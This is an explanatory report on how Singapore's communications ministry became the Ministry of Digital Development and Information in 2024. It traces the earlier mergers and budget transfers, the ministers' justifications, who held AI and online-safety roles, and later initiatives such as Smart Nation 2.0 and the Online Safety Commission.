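# Lawrence Wong's creation of Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information in 2024

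## What changed in July 2024, and what had already changed?

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) is the Singapore ministry responsible for digital policy, telecommunications and media regulation, cybersecurity, the public libraries and the government's public communications. It took that name on 8 July 2024, after being called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) since November 2012. Lawrence Wong announced the change on 13 May 2024, when he was Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Finance and had just accepted the President's invitation to form the next government. He became Prime Minister two days later.

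The Prime Minister's Office (2024) announced the new name in four sentences at the end of *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)*, a statement about the new Cabinet. The announcement set the date, tied the name to the ministry's "role in driving our national digital agenda", and added that the ministry would continue to oversee information policy and strategy, media development and public communications. It did not mention any office, agency or staff changing hands. The ministry had taken on its main new digital responsibilities more than eight months before the new name took effect, in a merger under Wong's predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong.

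### Ministries, statutory boards and the Prime Minister's Office

A Singapore ministry makes policy in its field under a minister who sits in the Cabinet. Statutory boards, which are public agencies with their own founding laws and staff, do much of the practical work. Each board answers to a minister and receives government grants through a ministry's budget. The government can therefore move a board to another ministry, changing the minister it answers to and the budget that funds it, while leaving the board itself largely unchanged.

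The Prime Minister's Office (PMO) ranks alongside the ministries and has its own budget. Its headquarters coordinates the ministries' work and the government's general policies, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Administration Programme* (2024). The PMO also includes offices whose work spans the whole government, such as the Elections Department and the Public Service Division, which manages the civil service.

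Some subjects, such as cybersecurity, belong formally to the PMO while another ministry's minister runs them. The Minister for Digital Development and Information made the order that brought new parts of the cybersecurity law into force in October 2025, but the permanent secretary for cybersecurity, the senior civil servant on the subject, signed it from the PMO (Singapore Government Gazette, *Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement) Notification 2025*, 2025). MDDI's budget funds the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). The digital offices that merged in 2023 had the same split between formal home and daily management, which explains why some official descriptions of them seem to contradict each other.

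### Earlier names

The ministry had changed its name and responsibilities several times before 2024. In 1985 the government dissolved the Ministry of Culture and moved its information division into a Ministry of Communications and Information, a name used again from 2012. In 1990 that division joined the government's cultural affairs staff in a Ministry of Information and the Arts. In 2001, more than twenty years before it got its present name, the ministry took over responsibility for information and communications technology from another ministry and became the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Arts. The aim, according to Gutzy Asia's *Singapore's MCI to be renamed Ministry of Digital Development and Information* (2024), was to attract foreign investors by putting oversight of the sector in one place.

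The November 2012 change is a useful comparison with that of 2024 because the ministry's functions changed along with its name. The Prime Minister's Office listed the moves in *PM Lee Hsien Loong on the Restructuring of MCYS and MICA* (2012). Arts, heritage and national resilience went to a new Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth, while REACH, the government's public feedback unit, came in from the former community development ministry. The renamed ministry, MCI, kept technology, media, design, the libraries and government communications.

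In October 2016 the government reorganised two of the ministry's statutory boards, the Infocomm Development Authority and the Media Development Authority, into two new ones. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) develops and regulates telecommunications and media, and the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds the government's own digital services. Both new boards began under MCI. GovTech's *Formation of the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group* (2017) traces the agency back to the Infocomm Development Authority.

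### GovTech leaves for the Prime Minister's Office, 2017

GovTech stayed under MCI for seven months. On 1 May 2017 the government moved it to the PMO as part of a reorganisation of Smart Nation, the national programme begun in late 2014 for using digital technology.

*Formation of The Smart Nation and Digital Government Group* (Prime Minister's Office, 2017) describes how the group (SNDGG) combined a new Smart Nation and Digital Government Office with GovTech, which became the agency that carried out the office's plans. The office took its staff from the Ministry of Finance's Digital Government Directorate, MCI's Government Technology Policy department, and the Smart Nation Programme Office, which was already in the Prime Minister's Office.

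SNDGG's tasks included a national digital identity system, a shared communications network for sensors, and, with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the promotion of electronic payments. It also took charge of the government's computing infrastructure and moving public services online. IMDA and cybersecurity stayed with MCI's minister.

Digital policy was now split roughly between the PMO, which handled the government's own use of technology, and MCI, which handled the industry, the public and the rules. The two areas always overlapped, since a national digital identity is as much a tool for banks and shoppers as for civil servants. The government made some provision for this from the start. MCI's minister became deputy chairman of the ministerial committee over SNDGG, and the minister in charge of GovTech also had to coordinate its strategy with IMDA's work on industry.

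### The merger of October 2023

On 12 September 2023 the government announced that SNDGG would merge with MCI's "digital development functions". The rest of MCI stayed outside the merged group, so the announcement's headline, *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and MCI to merge* (MDDI, 2023), is a little broader than the change itself.

SNDGG contributed the Smart Nation strategy, the digitalisation of government services, and the development and use of digital technologies across the country. This work came from the 2017 policy office and GovTech, the two components that SNDGG (2023) named in its copy of the statement. MCI contributed its work on the digital economy, digital skills and inclusion, the regulation of digital infrastructure and data, online regulation, and digital and cyber security. MCI had therefore been responsible for regulating online content well before "digital"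 was added to its name. Its older role of coordinating information policy and public communications across the government was not part of the merger.

The merger created an enlarged Smart Nation Group, which was to be part of the PMO, with MCI administering it from 23 October 2023. The government planned to carry out the merger in phases and left other details for the following months.

The statutory boards and agencies involved kept their status and structure, so GovTech did not merge with IMDA, and CSA remained a separate agency. The ministers and junior ministers kept their posts, as did the appointees at IMDA, CSA, GovTech and the National Library Board. Of these four agencies, only GovTech came under a different ministry's administration, since the other three were already under MCI.

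### The budget follows in April 2024

On paper, money and posts moved at the start of the next financial year, on 1 April 2024. In *Head U Prime Minister's Office* (2024), the Ministry of Finance projected that spending by the Prime Minister's Office (PMO) would fall by about half, from S$1.39 billion to S$681 million. Removing the former Smart Nation and Digital Government Office and GovTech from the PMO alone cut its projected spending by S$751 million. An increase of S$33.5 million for the Strategy Group, the PMO's planning arm, offset a small part of this cut. The PMO's staff list no longer included GovTech's 4,138 posts and shrank from 5,499 posts to 1,225.

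The corresponding entries are in MCI's budget, still under its old name. The Ministry of Finance's *Administration Programme* (2024) lists a new Smart Nation Group programme with 245 permanent staff and S$204 million, and a GovTech programme with 3,910 posts and S$523 million. Over the same period, permanent staff fell by 125 in MCI's central administration programme and by 136 in the PMO. These figures are consistent with MCI and the PMO contributing roughly equal numbers of staff to the Smart Nation Group, but the estimates contain no breakdown to confirm this.

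Parliament approved this division of money in the *Supply Act 2024* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2024), which provided S$681 million for the PMO. When Wong announced the new name in May, the ministry had been funding GovTech and the Smart Nation Group since the financial year began several weeks earlier.

Official descriptions differ slightly on where the group belonged. The Smart Nation Group described itself on its website as part of the PMO and administered by MCI, in line with the 2023 announcement. In May 2024 the Prime Minister's Office still included the group among the responsibilities of a Senior Minister in the PMO. But that year's budget listed the group's programme under MCI's headquarters, and a year later the Ministry of Finance (2025) placed the enlarged group "under" MDDI. The group probably kept a formal place in the PMO while the ministry managed it and held its budget, much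 as with cybersecurity. Either way, the ministry was running the group by October 2023 and paying for it from April 2024, both before July 2024.

### What moved on 8 July 2024

The records found show only a renaming. The best test is to compare the budgets from before and after, because transferring an office would normally add or remove a programme. MCI's budget for the 2024 financial year had seven programmes: administration, information, the National Library Board, IMDA, CSA, the Smart Nation Group and GovTech. The first budget under the new name, the Ministry of Finance's *Administration Programme* (2025), lists the same seven with the same codes.

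The staff and budget figures also give no sign that an office joined or left the ministry. The estimated number of posts in the ministry and its boards rose by less than 2 per cent, from 7,347 at the start of the 2024 financial year to 7,465 in the revised figures. GovTech gained about a hundred posts, and the Smart Nation Group fell from 245 to 228. Spending shifted more, but between programmes within the ministry's budget. The Smart Nation Group's expected spending for the year fell from S$204 million to S$89 million, while GovTech's rose from S$523 million to S$606 million.

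In 2023 MCI's mission was to engage hearts and minds to achieve a thriving digital future for all, and MDDI kept it almost word for word. The official description of the Smart Nation Group's work changed to include new language about online spaces that support citizens' wellbeing, but the programme itself continued.

In a written answer to Parliament on 6 August 2024, MDDI (2024) called the new name "a natural progression from our expanded work scope" after the October 2023 merger and said it reflected "the role we already play". The ministry did not present the renaming as a transfer either.

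SNDGG and MCI merged in October 2023, before the ministry took its new name in the 2024 financial year. The merger date appears in a footnote to the Ministry of Finance's *Head Q Ministry of Digital Development and Information* (2025). The text it accompanies can suggest that the merger and the new name came together, because it refers to the merger of SNDGG and MCI "to form MDDI". It gives that merger as the main reason the ministry's spending rose by S$949 million, or 50 per cent, between the 2023 and 2024 financial years, with support for public service media as a further cause.

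| Date | What moved | What stayed as it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2017 | GovTech and MCI's government technology policy staff went to the PMO, as did digital government staff from the Ministry of Finance | IMDA and cybersecurity remained with MCI's minister |
| 23 October 2023 | SNDGG and MCI's digital development functions began to merge into the Smart Nation Group, in the PMO but under MCI's administration | The agencies' status and structure, and the office-holders |
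| 1 April 2024 | The budgets and posts of GovTech and the former SNDGG office went from the PMO's accounts to MCI's | The ministry's name |
| 8 July 2024 | No office or staff, on the records found; MCI became MDDI | The ministry's seven budget programmes |

Legal powers are harder to trace than staff and money. The Prime Minister assigns departments and subjects to ministers by notification under Article 30 of Singapore's constitution. Legal Wires' *Constitution of the Republic of Singapore (Ministerial Responsibility) Notification 2025* identifies a notification from 2024 that stayed in force until the following year. Any legal reassignment that came with the new name would be in its schedules. The May 2024 announcement, the ministry's answer to Parliament and the budgets show no sign of a reassignment, but these documents could not rule it out.

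## How did Wong and his ministers justify the new name?

Wong explained the new name at his press conference on 13 May 2024, though not in his prepared remarks. *DPM Lawrence Wong at the Press Conference on the New Cabinet Line-Up* (Wong, 2024), the text of his opening statement, is mostly about personnel. Wong said he would keep every minister in place until the end of the term to avoid disruption, and he named the cost of living and jobs as immediate concerns. The closest reference to digital policy is a line giving Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat oversight of technology and research.

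That day's written announcement included only one of Wong's reasons for the new name. The others come from news reports of the press conference. VietnamPlus, a Vietnamese news site, summarised his reasons from Singapore media, and Gutzy Asia quoted some of his words directly.

### Wong's argument

Wong said that the digital policy office and GovTech, both under the Prime Minister's Office, had led some of the government's digital projects, while MCI had led others. He thought it "better administratively" to bring these efforts together in "a coherent national digital strategy" that would also cover newer areas such as AI. He said the change was "not just a renaming exercise" because the new name reflected a new mindset and orientation. According to Gutzy Asia, he also meant it as a strong signal of Singapore's commitment to digitalisation and wanted to speed up that work.

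The first half of this is an argument for the merger of October 2023. By May 2024, MCI had been running the combined Smart Nation Group for almost seven months. The ministry had already said in September 2023 that combining the offices would help the government advance "the full range of the digital agenda". Wong was Deputy Prime Minister in the government that made that decision, so it is unsurprising that he gave much the same reason for it.

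The remaining argument for the name itself is the new mindset, which is hard to test. Wong attaches no target, deadline or new money to it in either report. "Not just a renaming exercise" is a fair description if the merger and the name count as one reform carried out in stages, but it is much harder to defend for July 2024 alone, when the budgets show no office moving.

A name can still help companies and foreign governments see which ministry to approach, though some of them apparently knew already. Josephine Teo, who led MCI and then MDDI, said in May 2024 that conference hosts had for some time been introducing her as "Singapore's digital minister".

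### A new mindset or a natural progression?

Teo made a more modest case than Wong. In a Facebook post on the day of the announcement, she called the renaming a "meaningful and timely move" and said the ministry had taken on a "broader digital portfolio", as Chua (2024) reported in *Renaming of MCI to MDDI a 'meaningful & timely move'*.

Teo (2024) spoke more plainly to a business audience three days later. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Business Awards*, she said the change was "actually not at all surprising" to people in government. She called it "a natural progression" from accelerating changes in the ministry's work, and said it followed from the previous year's "decisive move" to merge. The ministry repeated the phrase "natural progression" in its answer to Parliament that August.

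By then Teo was describing Wong's own explanation in similar terms. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at MDDI Family Scholarship Ceremony*, Teo (2024) said Wong had explained that the name followed naturally from the ministry's existing work and showed that digitalisation was a national priority. This is quite different from the new mindset in the press reports. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can use a name both to recognise past changes and to encourage new ones, but they lead to different expectations. If Wong was right, officials should have started to work differently or faster after July 2024, whereas on Teo's account the important change had already happened.

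Neil Parekh, a member of Parliament, asked in a written question what considerations lay behind the new name, how it would "give urgency to the national effort towards digital development", and whether the ministry would involve chambers of commerce and trade associations.

MDDI answered the first and third parts. On the third, it said it already worked with the Singapore Business Federation, the Singapore Computer Society and the technology industry association SGTech to train workers and help firms digitalise. All three had pledged support for its recent Digital Enterprise Blueprint.

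The ministry gave no direct answer on urgency. Its closest response was a list of work that it and other agencies had been deepening "over the years", including trade agreements on the digital economy, upgrades to the national broadband network and automated immigration clearance at the airport. It did not identify a project that the new name would speed up, or explain how the name would produce the faster progress Wong reportedly hoped for. If the name only described a role the ministry was already playing, it is not obvious why any project should have sped up.

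### Does the name fit the work?

The best evidence that the new name fits the ministry's work is its staffing. Teo said in her speech to the business awards that about half of the ministry's "7,000-plus officers" were developing digital services for the government. The 2024 budget supports her figure, since GovTech had 53 per cent of the posts in the ministry and its boards.

Nearly all of that half came with GovTech. Without it, the ministry and its boards would have had about 3,400 posts, many of them in libraries, media and public communications. The one-half figure is a good reason for putting "digital" in the name after the merger, though the name fits largely because of the merger. The figure is a poor measure of the ministry's work as a regulator, because it covers people who build services and not those who write rules for AI or online content.

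The new name also dropped "Communications", although the ministry continued to regulate telecommunications and coordinate the government's public communications. Teo seems to have expected questions about this. According to Chua, Teo said in her Facebook post that coordinating information policy, media development and public communications remained critical roles.

In August 2024 Teo told scholarship recipients that the ministry had preferred "Digital Development" to "Digital Technologies", "Digital Advancement" and "Digital Innovation". She explained that the alternatives covered the tools, but the ministry also cared about "their impact on people and communities". She wanted the ministry to be a "best-in-class developer of Digital Singapore", which she said included protecting trustworthy information. This explanation is the most specific that either she or Wong gave for the wording. She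 gave it to the scholarship recipients a month after the name took effect, but had already given it to staff at a conference in July.

### How much of the case was about AI and online safety?

On 13 May Wong mentioned AI as one of the new areas the national strategy would cover. The reports of his answer include no comments from him on AI's risks or online safety.

Teo's statement of the same day put more weight on regulation. MLex's *Singapore's communications ministry to become digital development ministry to reflect broader scope* (2024) summarised her broader portfolio as cybersecurity and the regulation of digital infrastructure, data protection and online content. VietnamPlus gave a similar list, while Chua left out online content. None of these summaries mentioned AI, though Teo may have.

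AI took up most of Teo's speech on 16 May, but she did not offer it as the reason for the new name. She moved from the renaming to her invitations to speak abroad, and then to a question she often heard at conferences about why Singapore treated AI as a national priority.

Her answer was mainly economic. Real median wages had grown by about 2 per cent a year over the previous decade, and sustaining that growth would require higher productivity. She argued that AI could raise productivity in many kinds of work if ordinary firms adopted it, not just the most advanced ones. As an example from government, she cited a tool the port authority was developing to check 12,000 ship insurance documents a year, which she expected to save 270 working days.

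She discussed risks more briefly, saying that AI might displace workers and disrupt businesses and promising support for people willing to adapt. On AI governance, she said the aim was to benefit from innovation "while managing the downside risks", and she pointed to AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that IMDA had developed with companies. The government had set up a foundation in 2023 to extend that project. Because IMDA was one of the ministry's own boards, AI was not really a new area for the ministry when Wong spoke.

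The speech mentioned online safety only in the phrase "counter online harms", one item in a list of seven kinds of work. The Straits Times printed an abridged version on 21 May under the headline *Widespread adoption of AI is a national priority* (Teo, 2024). That version used the gentler phrase "strengthen cybersecurity and online safety" and gave the subject no more space.

MDDI gave AI more prominence in August, in its answer to Parekh. It said that technologies such as AI were "driving unprecedented change" and brought both opportunities and "significant risks that we must address". It listed "shoring up AI governance" among its current tasks. Of the official explanations, this one connected the new name to the risks of AI most clearly, but MDDI did not say what those risks were. It also did not mention online harms by name, only laws that it regularly updated to deal with new threats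 "in the digital domain".

### Outside reaction

A commentary by Mothership (2024), a Singapore news site, linked the name to digital threats more strongly than Wong or Teo had. It described a Hong Kong employee who paid out US$25 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The site called the renaming "a clear sign" that Wong's government took digital defence seriously.

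Most of Mothership's evidence came from before the announcement. It cited Teo's appearances at the World Economic Forum in 2023 and 2024, and her account of MCI's work on cybercrime and AI rules in that year's budget debate. These are decent reasons to think she took the subject seriously, but she did all of it as Minister for Communications and Information.

The records found contain no substantial published criticism of the new name's cost or necessity, and no official figure for the cost. The expenses included at least a new logo, which Teo presented at the scholarship ceremony in August.

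### The trade ministry in 2026

Wong announced a similar change on 22 July 2026, when he said that the Ministry of Trade and Industry would become the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry. This time he gave the reason in his prepared remarks. Energy was becoming "increasingly central" to Singapore's competitiveness, industrial transformation and long-term resilience, said Wong (2026) in *PM Lawrence Wong at the Press Conference*. The Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments* (2026) set the date as 1 October 2026 and said the name reflected the ministry's "growing focus on energy matters".

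This was close to the reasoning of 2024, when the government also chose a name to match work that had already grown. Ang (2026), in *Singapore's MTI becomes Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry*, reports that Wong told reporters the trade ministry's scope had expanded greatly and gave its study of nuclear power as an example. He compared energy to water, long a national concern in Singapore, and said the hard part would be making energy clean.

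The energy change came with a new division of work between ministers. Ang reported that Wong thought energy now needed its own full minister, while another dealt with trade negotiations. Tan See Leng, who was already handling energy at the ministry, gave up his post as Minister for Manpower to concentrate on energy and industry. In 2024, by contrast, Wong had kept Teo and the other ministers in the jobs they already held.

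## Who was put in charge of digital, AI and online safety policy?

Josephine Teo, who had led MCI since May 2021, stayed on to lead MDDI. Wong made few changes to the ministry's leadership in May 2024 and kept every full minister in post until the end of the term. He said they already had plenty of work to finish and some had only just started new programmes. He kept the finance ministry himself for the same reason, and most of the new promotions went to junior office-holders. If he won the next election, he planned to move ministers of his own political generation between ministries to widen their experience.

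Before joining the ministry, Teo was Minister for Manpower from 2018 to 2021. The Parliament of Singapore's list of her appointments, *Mrs Josephine Teo*, gives her title as Minister for Digital Development and Information from 15 May 2021, three years before that title existed. Parliament evidently treats the old and new titles as one continuous post.

### The line-up of May 2024

An annex to the Prime Minister's Office announcement of May 2024 listed each office-holder's ministry and any "concurrent responsibilities", which are named subjects or agencies that a politician looks after in addition to a ministry post. Teo's were cybersecurity and "assisting and advising the PM on Smart Nation Strategy". She was also Second Minister for Home Affairs, in the ministry that oversees the police.

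Two Senior Ministers of State worked under her. Janil Puthucheary oversaw GovTech and also worked at the Ministry of Health. The government had put him in charge of GovTech when the agency moved to the PMO in 2017, according to GovInsider's *Singapore appoints Puthucheary as GovTech Minister, Agency moves to Prime Minister's Office*. Tan Kiat How oversaw REACH, the public feedback unit, and held a second post at the Ministry of National Development.

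Rahayu Mahzam was the ministry's only new appointment. Wong promoted her to Minister of State and moved her there from the Ministry of Law, while she kept her post at the Ministry of Health. The annex lists no subject for her. She had worked at the ministry before. According to Human Resources Online, the 2021 reshuffle that brought Teo to MCI also made Rahayu a parliamentary secretary there and Tan a Minister of State.

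Several people outside the ministry also had roles in digital policy. Teo Chee Hean was a Senior Minister in the Prime Minister's Office whose responsibilities included the Smart Nation Group, national security, population and climate change. Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat oversaw technology and research as chairman of the National Research Foundation. Lee Hsien Loong, who had also become a Senior Minister, remained chairman of the Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council.

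Smart Nation had more than one political overseer, since Josephine Teo's ministry ran the group from day to day. Most likely, Teo Chee Hean oversaw it formally from the PMO while Josephine Teo directed most of its work, but the annex does not describe how they shared responsibility.

Her title also varied. She became Minister-in-charge of the Smart Nation Initiative and of CSA in May 2021, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (April 2021)* (2021). Lee (2021) announced the same two roles in *Remarks by PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Press Conference*. The May 2024 annex used the weaker wording about assisting and advising, but by November 2024 an official biography, the Prime Minister's Office's *Mrs Josephine TEO*, again called her Minister-in-charge of Smart Nation and Cybersecurity. Any one of these titles is therefore weak evidence of her role.

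### Who handled AI and online safety?

In May 2024, AI and online safety came within Teo's general responsibility for the ministry and were not separately named responsibilities. The Prime Minister's Office did assign each of several other subjects that cut across ministries, such as ageing, municipal services and Muslim affairs, to a named politician.

The evidence for this is stronger on AI. Teo had publicly made the government's case for AI that May, and IMDA's work on AI testing came under her ministry. But in its August 2024 answer to Parliament, MDDI said it shared work including AI governance with "other agencies across the Government". Heng's oversight of technology and research presumably included some AI research.

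At the press conference on his next Cabinet, on 21 May 2025, Prime Minister Wong said that Teo would continue at MDDI and added, "She is overseeing important work there including our AI strategies" (Wong, 2025, *Remarks by PM Lawrence Wong at the Press Conference*). This is the clearest official statement of who led on AI. Wong was describing work already under way and did not create a new AI post.

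Wong made the remark while discussing the ministries that "lead our economic agenda". He covered security and social policy separately and did not include MDDI under either, although its minister was responsible for cybersecurity and online content. Teo also emphasised the economy when she spoke about AI.

There is no comparable remark about online safety, so the case that Teo was in charge of it rests on what her ministry regulated. MLex reported that in May 2024 she described her portfolio as including online content. She also used legal powers over that content. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records an order of 11 June 2025 under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019. The order designated the website and social media pages of The Online Citizen, a Singapore news outlet, as "declared online locations". The power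 concerns false statements, which are only one part of online safety, but its use shows that the minister for digital development made decisions about particular publishers.

Teo's second post, as Second Minister for Home Affairs, may have helped here because it let her take part in both her own ministry's regulation of online content and Home Affairs' work on crime. She held the post until May 2025, when Edwin Tong, the new Minister for Law, took it over.

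The junior ministers' titles don't show who handled AI or online safety under Teo. Puthucheary had named responsibility for an agency and Tan for a feedback unit, while Rahayu had no named responsibility.

### How the Prime Minister assigns subjects

The public learns who has which job from a Cabinet announcement, but the Prime Minister makes the legal assignment by notification under Article 30 of the constitution. Legal Wires describes how the 2025 notification, S 415/2025, works.

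The first schedule lists each minister's name, title, departments and subjects. Further schedules list each ministry's subjects, and one of them covers Digital Development and Information. The Prime Minister keeps anything in his own schedule that he has not assigned to someone else. Wong also remained Minister for Finance under the notification.

The constitution or an Act of Parliament overrides these assignments where it expressly gives a function to one or more particular ministers. Further directions from the Prime Minister can also override them. A lawyer checking who may use a power over online content would therefore need to read the Act that creates the power as well as the notification.

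The notification can also come later than the appointments it covers. Wong's new Cabinet took office on 23 May 2025, but he did not make the notification until 17 June. It applies retroactively from 23 May, so it covers decisions taken in the 25 days between, including the order against The Online Citizen. An amendment, S 474/2025, followed on 2 July.

S 415/2025 replaced the 2024 notification, S 470/2024. Their schedules would show whether AI, online safety or the Smart Nation Group was formally among the ministry's subjects. Legal Wires gives the 2025 schedule headings but not the entries beneath them. It is also unclear whether Wong amended the 2024 notification to reflect the ministry's new name on 8 July.

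The Singapore Government Directory's *Ministry of Digital Development and Information*, as it stood in May 2026, gives a rough idea of the ministry's responsibilities. It groups them under information, info-communications, broadcasting and libraries, with data protection as a further item. The list includes "Broadcasting and Internet Regulation", the regulation of films and newspapers, and "Public Sector IT Services and Security", but does not mention AI or online safety.

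The list has no legal force, and parts of it look outdated. The mission statement above it is not the ministry's current one and still mentions design and "cultivating learning communities". The directory's list of offices is more useful on AI because it includes a National AI Group, alongside CSA, REACH and two Smart Nation offices. No office has online safety in its name, but the media, information policy or digital society divisions, which the directory also lists, could handle that work.

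### Posts in both MDDI and the Prime Minister's Office

Smart Nation and cybersecurity kept a formal place in the PMO after July 2024, and senior civil servants linked the PMO to the ministry by holding posts in both. The October 2025 cybersecurity order in the Singapore Government Gazette names Joseph Leong as the PMO's permanent secretary, and the Singapore Government Directory lists him as MDDI's.

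Chng Kai Fong's career shows how this arrangement developed. According to the Public Service Division's *New Permanent Secretary Appointment and Changes In Permanent Secretary Appointments*, he joined the leadership of SNDGG, in the PMO, in 2021. He added posts at MCI and in cybersecurity the following year, so he held posts in both organisations before they merged. He later gave up the SNDGG post, and his title at the ministry changed with its name in July 2024. The same document announced that from 1 October 2025 he would be Permanent Secretary (Development) at MDDI while also serving in the PMO as Permanent Secretary for development, Smart Nation and cybersecurity.

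The formal split therefore outlasted the renaming by more than a year. It probably made little difference to daily work, since the same people held posts on both sides. Being in the PMO may have helped them get other ministries to adopt common systems or security rules, but the official announcements do not give a reason for keeping the split.

The same changes brought in Tan Chye Hee, a former police officer who had become director of the Internal Security Department, Singapore's domestic intelligence agency, in 2020. He took over as Permanent Secretary (Information and Development) at MDDI and held a similar post at the Ministry of Home Affairs. Teo had given up her own Home Affairs post four months earlier, so the senior figure shared by the two ministries was now a civil servant instead of a politician.

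### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Wong won the general election of May 2025 and announced a new Cabinet on 21 May. A year earlier he had spoken of rotating ministers, but he now said that rising trade barriers and sharper competition meant the economic ministries needed experienced people. Teo kept her post, and most of the changes in digital policy roles involved other people.

| Office-holder | From May 2024 | From May 2025 | From July 2026 |
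|---|---|---|---|
| Josephine Teo | Minister; cybersecurity; advising the Prime Minister on Smart Nation strategy | Minister; minister-in-charge of cybersecurity and the Smart Nation Group | No change announced |
| Janil Puthucheary | Senior Minister of State; GovTech | Left the ministry | |
| Tan Kiat How | Senior Minister of State; REACH | Senior Minister of State | No change announced |
| Rahayu Mahzam | Minister of State | Minister of State | No change announced |
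| Jasmin Lau | | Minister of State | Senior Minister of State; also Acting Minister for Manpower |
| Teo Chee Hean | Smart Nation Group, from the PMO | Retired | |
| Heng Swee Keat | Technology and research, from the PMO | Retired | |

Wong said that Josephine Teo would also be "Minister-in-charge of our Smart Nation initiative". She had held almost the same title since 2021, but she probably also took over the Smart Nation Group from Teo Chee Hean, who retired that month. The evidence is that the Parliament of Singapore lists her as minister-in-charge of "Cybersecurity & Smart Nation Group" from 23 May 2025. The move would have put the group's political oversight and its budget under the same minister. Wong gave Teo Chee Hean's other work to K Shanmugam, who took national security, and Gan Kim Yong, who took climate change and population.

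Heng retired as well. Wong made Tan See Leng minister-in-charge of energy and of science and technology at the trade ministry, but did not say whether this included Heng's role at the National Research Foundation.

Puthucheary moved to the education and environment ministries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2025)*. The statement did not say who would take over GovTech from him. Jasmin Lau, a newly elected member of Parliament, joined MDDI and the Ministry of Education as Minister of State. Tan Kiat How stayed at MDDI, but his second post changed from National Development to Health. In March 2026 MDDI listed its political office-holders as Teo, Tan, Rahayu and Lau.

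On 22 July 2026, Wong promoted Lau to Senior Minister of State and made her Acting Minister for Manpower in place of Tan See Leng. Both changes took effect on 27 July, 14 months after she entered government. She gave up her education post, but Wong said she would be "continuing her responsibilities in MDDI", without specifying what they were. The Prime Minister's Office also appointed Foo Cexiang as a Minister of State at Manpower, which gave her some help with the larger of her two jobs.

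## What has the ministry done on AI and online safety since?

Twelve weeks after the ministry took its new name, Wong launched Smart Nation 2.0, a revision of the Smart Nation programme. It is the closest thing to the "coherent national digital strategy" that Wong had argued for in May 2024, so it is a reasonable place to start assessing whether creating the ministry gave Singapore a single strategy.

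MDDI's *Launch of Smart Nation 2* (2024) sets out three goals: trust, growth and community. Under trust, the government wanted more reliable digital services and better protection from scams, cyberbullying and other online harms. Growth covered help for workers and businesses, optional AI lessons of five to ten hours in schools, and another S$120 million for AI for Science, a programme for using AI in scientific research. Community covered teaching more people everyday digital skills and keeping key services open in person for those who could not use digital channels.

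This programme is wider than the one SNDGG took on in 2017, which centred on digital identity, electronic payments and the government's own services. The merger of October 2023 probably made the new programme easier to write. Before then, the PMO ran the Smart Nation strategy and MCI handled online regulation, but by October 2024 one ministry did both. The new name is a less likely cause, because it came only twelve weeks before the strategy and the ministry said that the three goals reflected concerns citizens had raised over several years.

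Parts of the programme still depended on other bodies. The Ministry of Education's schools would teach the AI lessons. The announcement did not name a body to run AI for Science, but it would probably be the National Research Foundation, which handled public research funding. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) credited the foundation with supporting a later commitment of more than S$1 billion to public AI research and talent between 2025 and 2030.

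### An agency for victims of online harm

The most specific promise in Smart Nation 2.0 was a new agency, backed by a new law, that would act for victims of online harm. Victims could already go to court, and regulators already had some powers over platforms, but the new agency was meant to get harmful material stopped faster.

Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025. The Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026, almost 21 months after Wong announced the plan. According to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026), the Act covers 13 categories of harm, and the Commission began with five: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, online harassment, online stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harass them). The government said it would add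 the other eight in stages but gave no dates.

The Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026) describes how a case proceeds. A victim of harassment or stalking must first report it to the platform, and can go to the Commission if the platform does not respond adequately within 24 hours. Victims of the other three harms can go to the Commission directly. If there is reason to suspect harm, the Commissioner can order the person who posted the material, the administrator of the group or page, or the platform itself to act. An order might require a platform to disable access to a video or restrict an account. Disobeying an order is a crime.

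If a platform or administrator refuses to comply, internet providers may then have to block the site in Singapore, and app stores may have to stop offering the platform's app there, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches online safety commission to tackle digital abuse* (2026).

The Act also lets victims sue. A victim can send a platform or administrator a formal notice of the harm, which requires the recipient to respond reasonably, and can claim damages if it does not. For intimate images and images of child abuse, a court that finds for the victim must award at least S$5,000 for each image or recording, so the victim does not have to prove a financial loss of that size. Victims can ask the Commission to help identify the person who harmed them, provided they are considering a civil case.

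People who disagree with a decision can ask the Commissioner to reconsider it within 14 days, and can then appeal to an independent panel. The Minister for Digital Development and Information appointed the panel's six members for three years.

MDDI has shared this work with the Ministry of Law since the Commission opened. The two ministries announced the opening together, and on 24 June 2026 each issued a notice to bring part of the Act into force. MDDI's notice covered most of the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act Commencement Notification* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 (Commencement) (No. 2) Notification* (2026) records the Minister for Law's notice. This second notice probably dealt with the civil claims, since the Ministry of Law runs the website where victims find the form for notifying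 a platform. The first Commissioner, Francis Ng, also came from that ministry and had held a senior post as a prosecutor.

This law does not seem to have needed either the merger or the new name. MCI was already regulating online content before October 2023, and the Ministry of Law took no part in the merger. At most, the merger brought the plan into the Smart Nation programme, where a prime minister backed it at a public launch.

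Early figures suggest that people are using the Commission. Sardar (2026), in *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*, found that doxxing and harassment were the most common complaints. Some of the reports were referred to platforms, and more than 90 per cent of those had led to a resolution.

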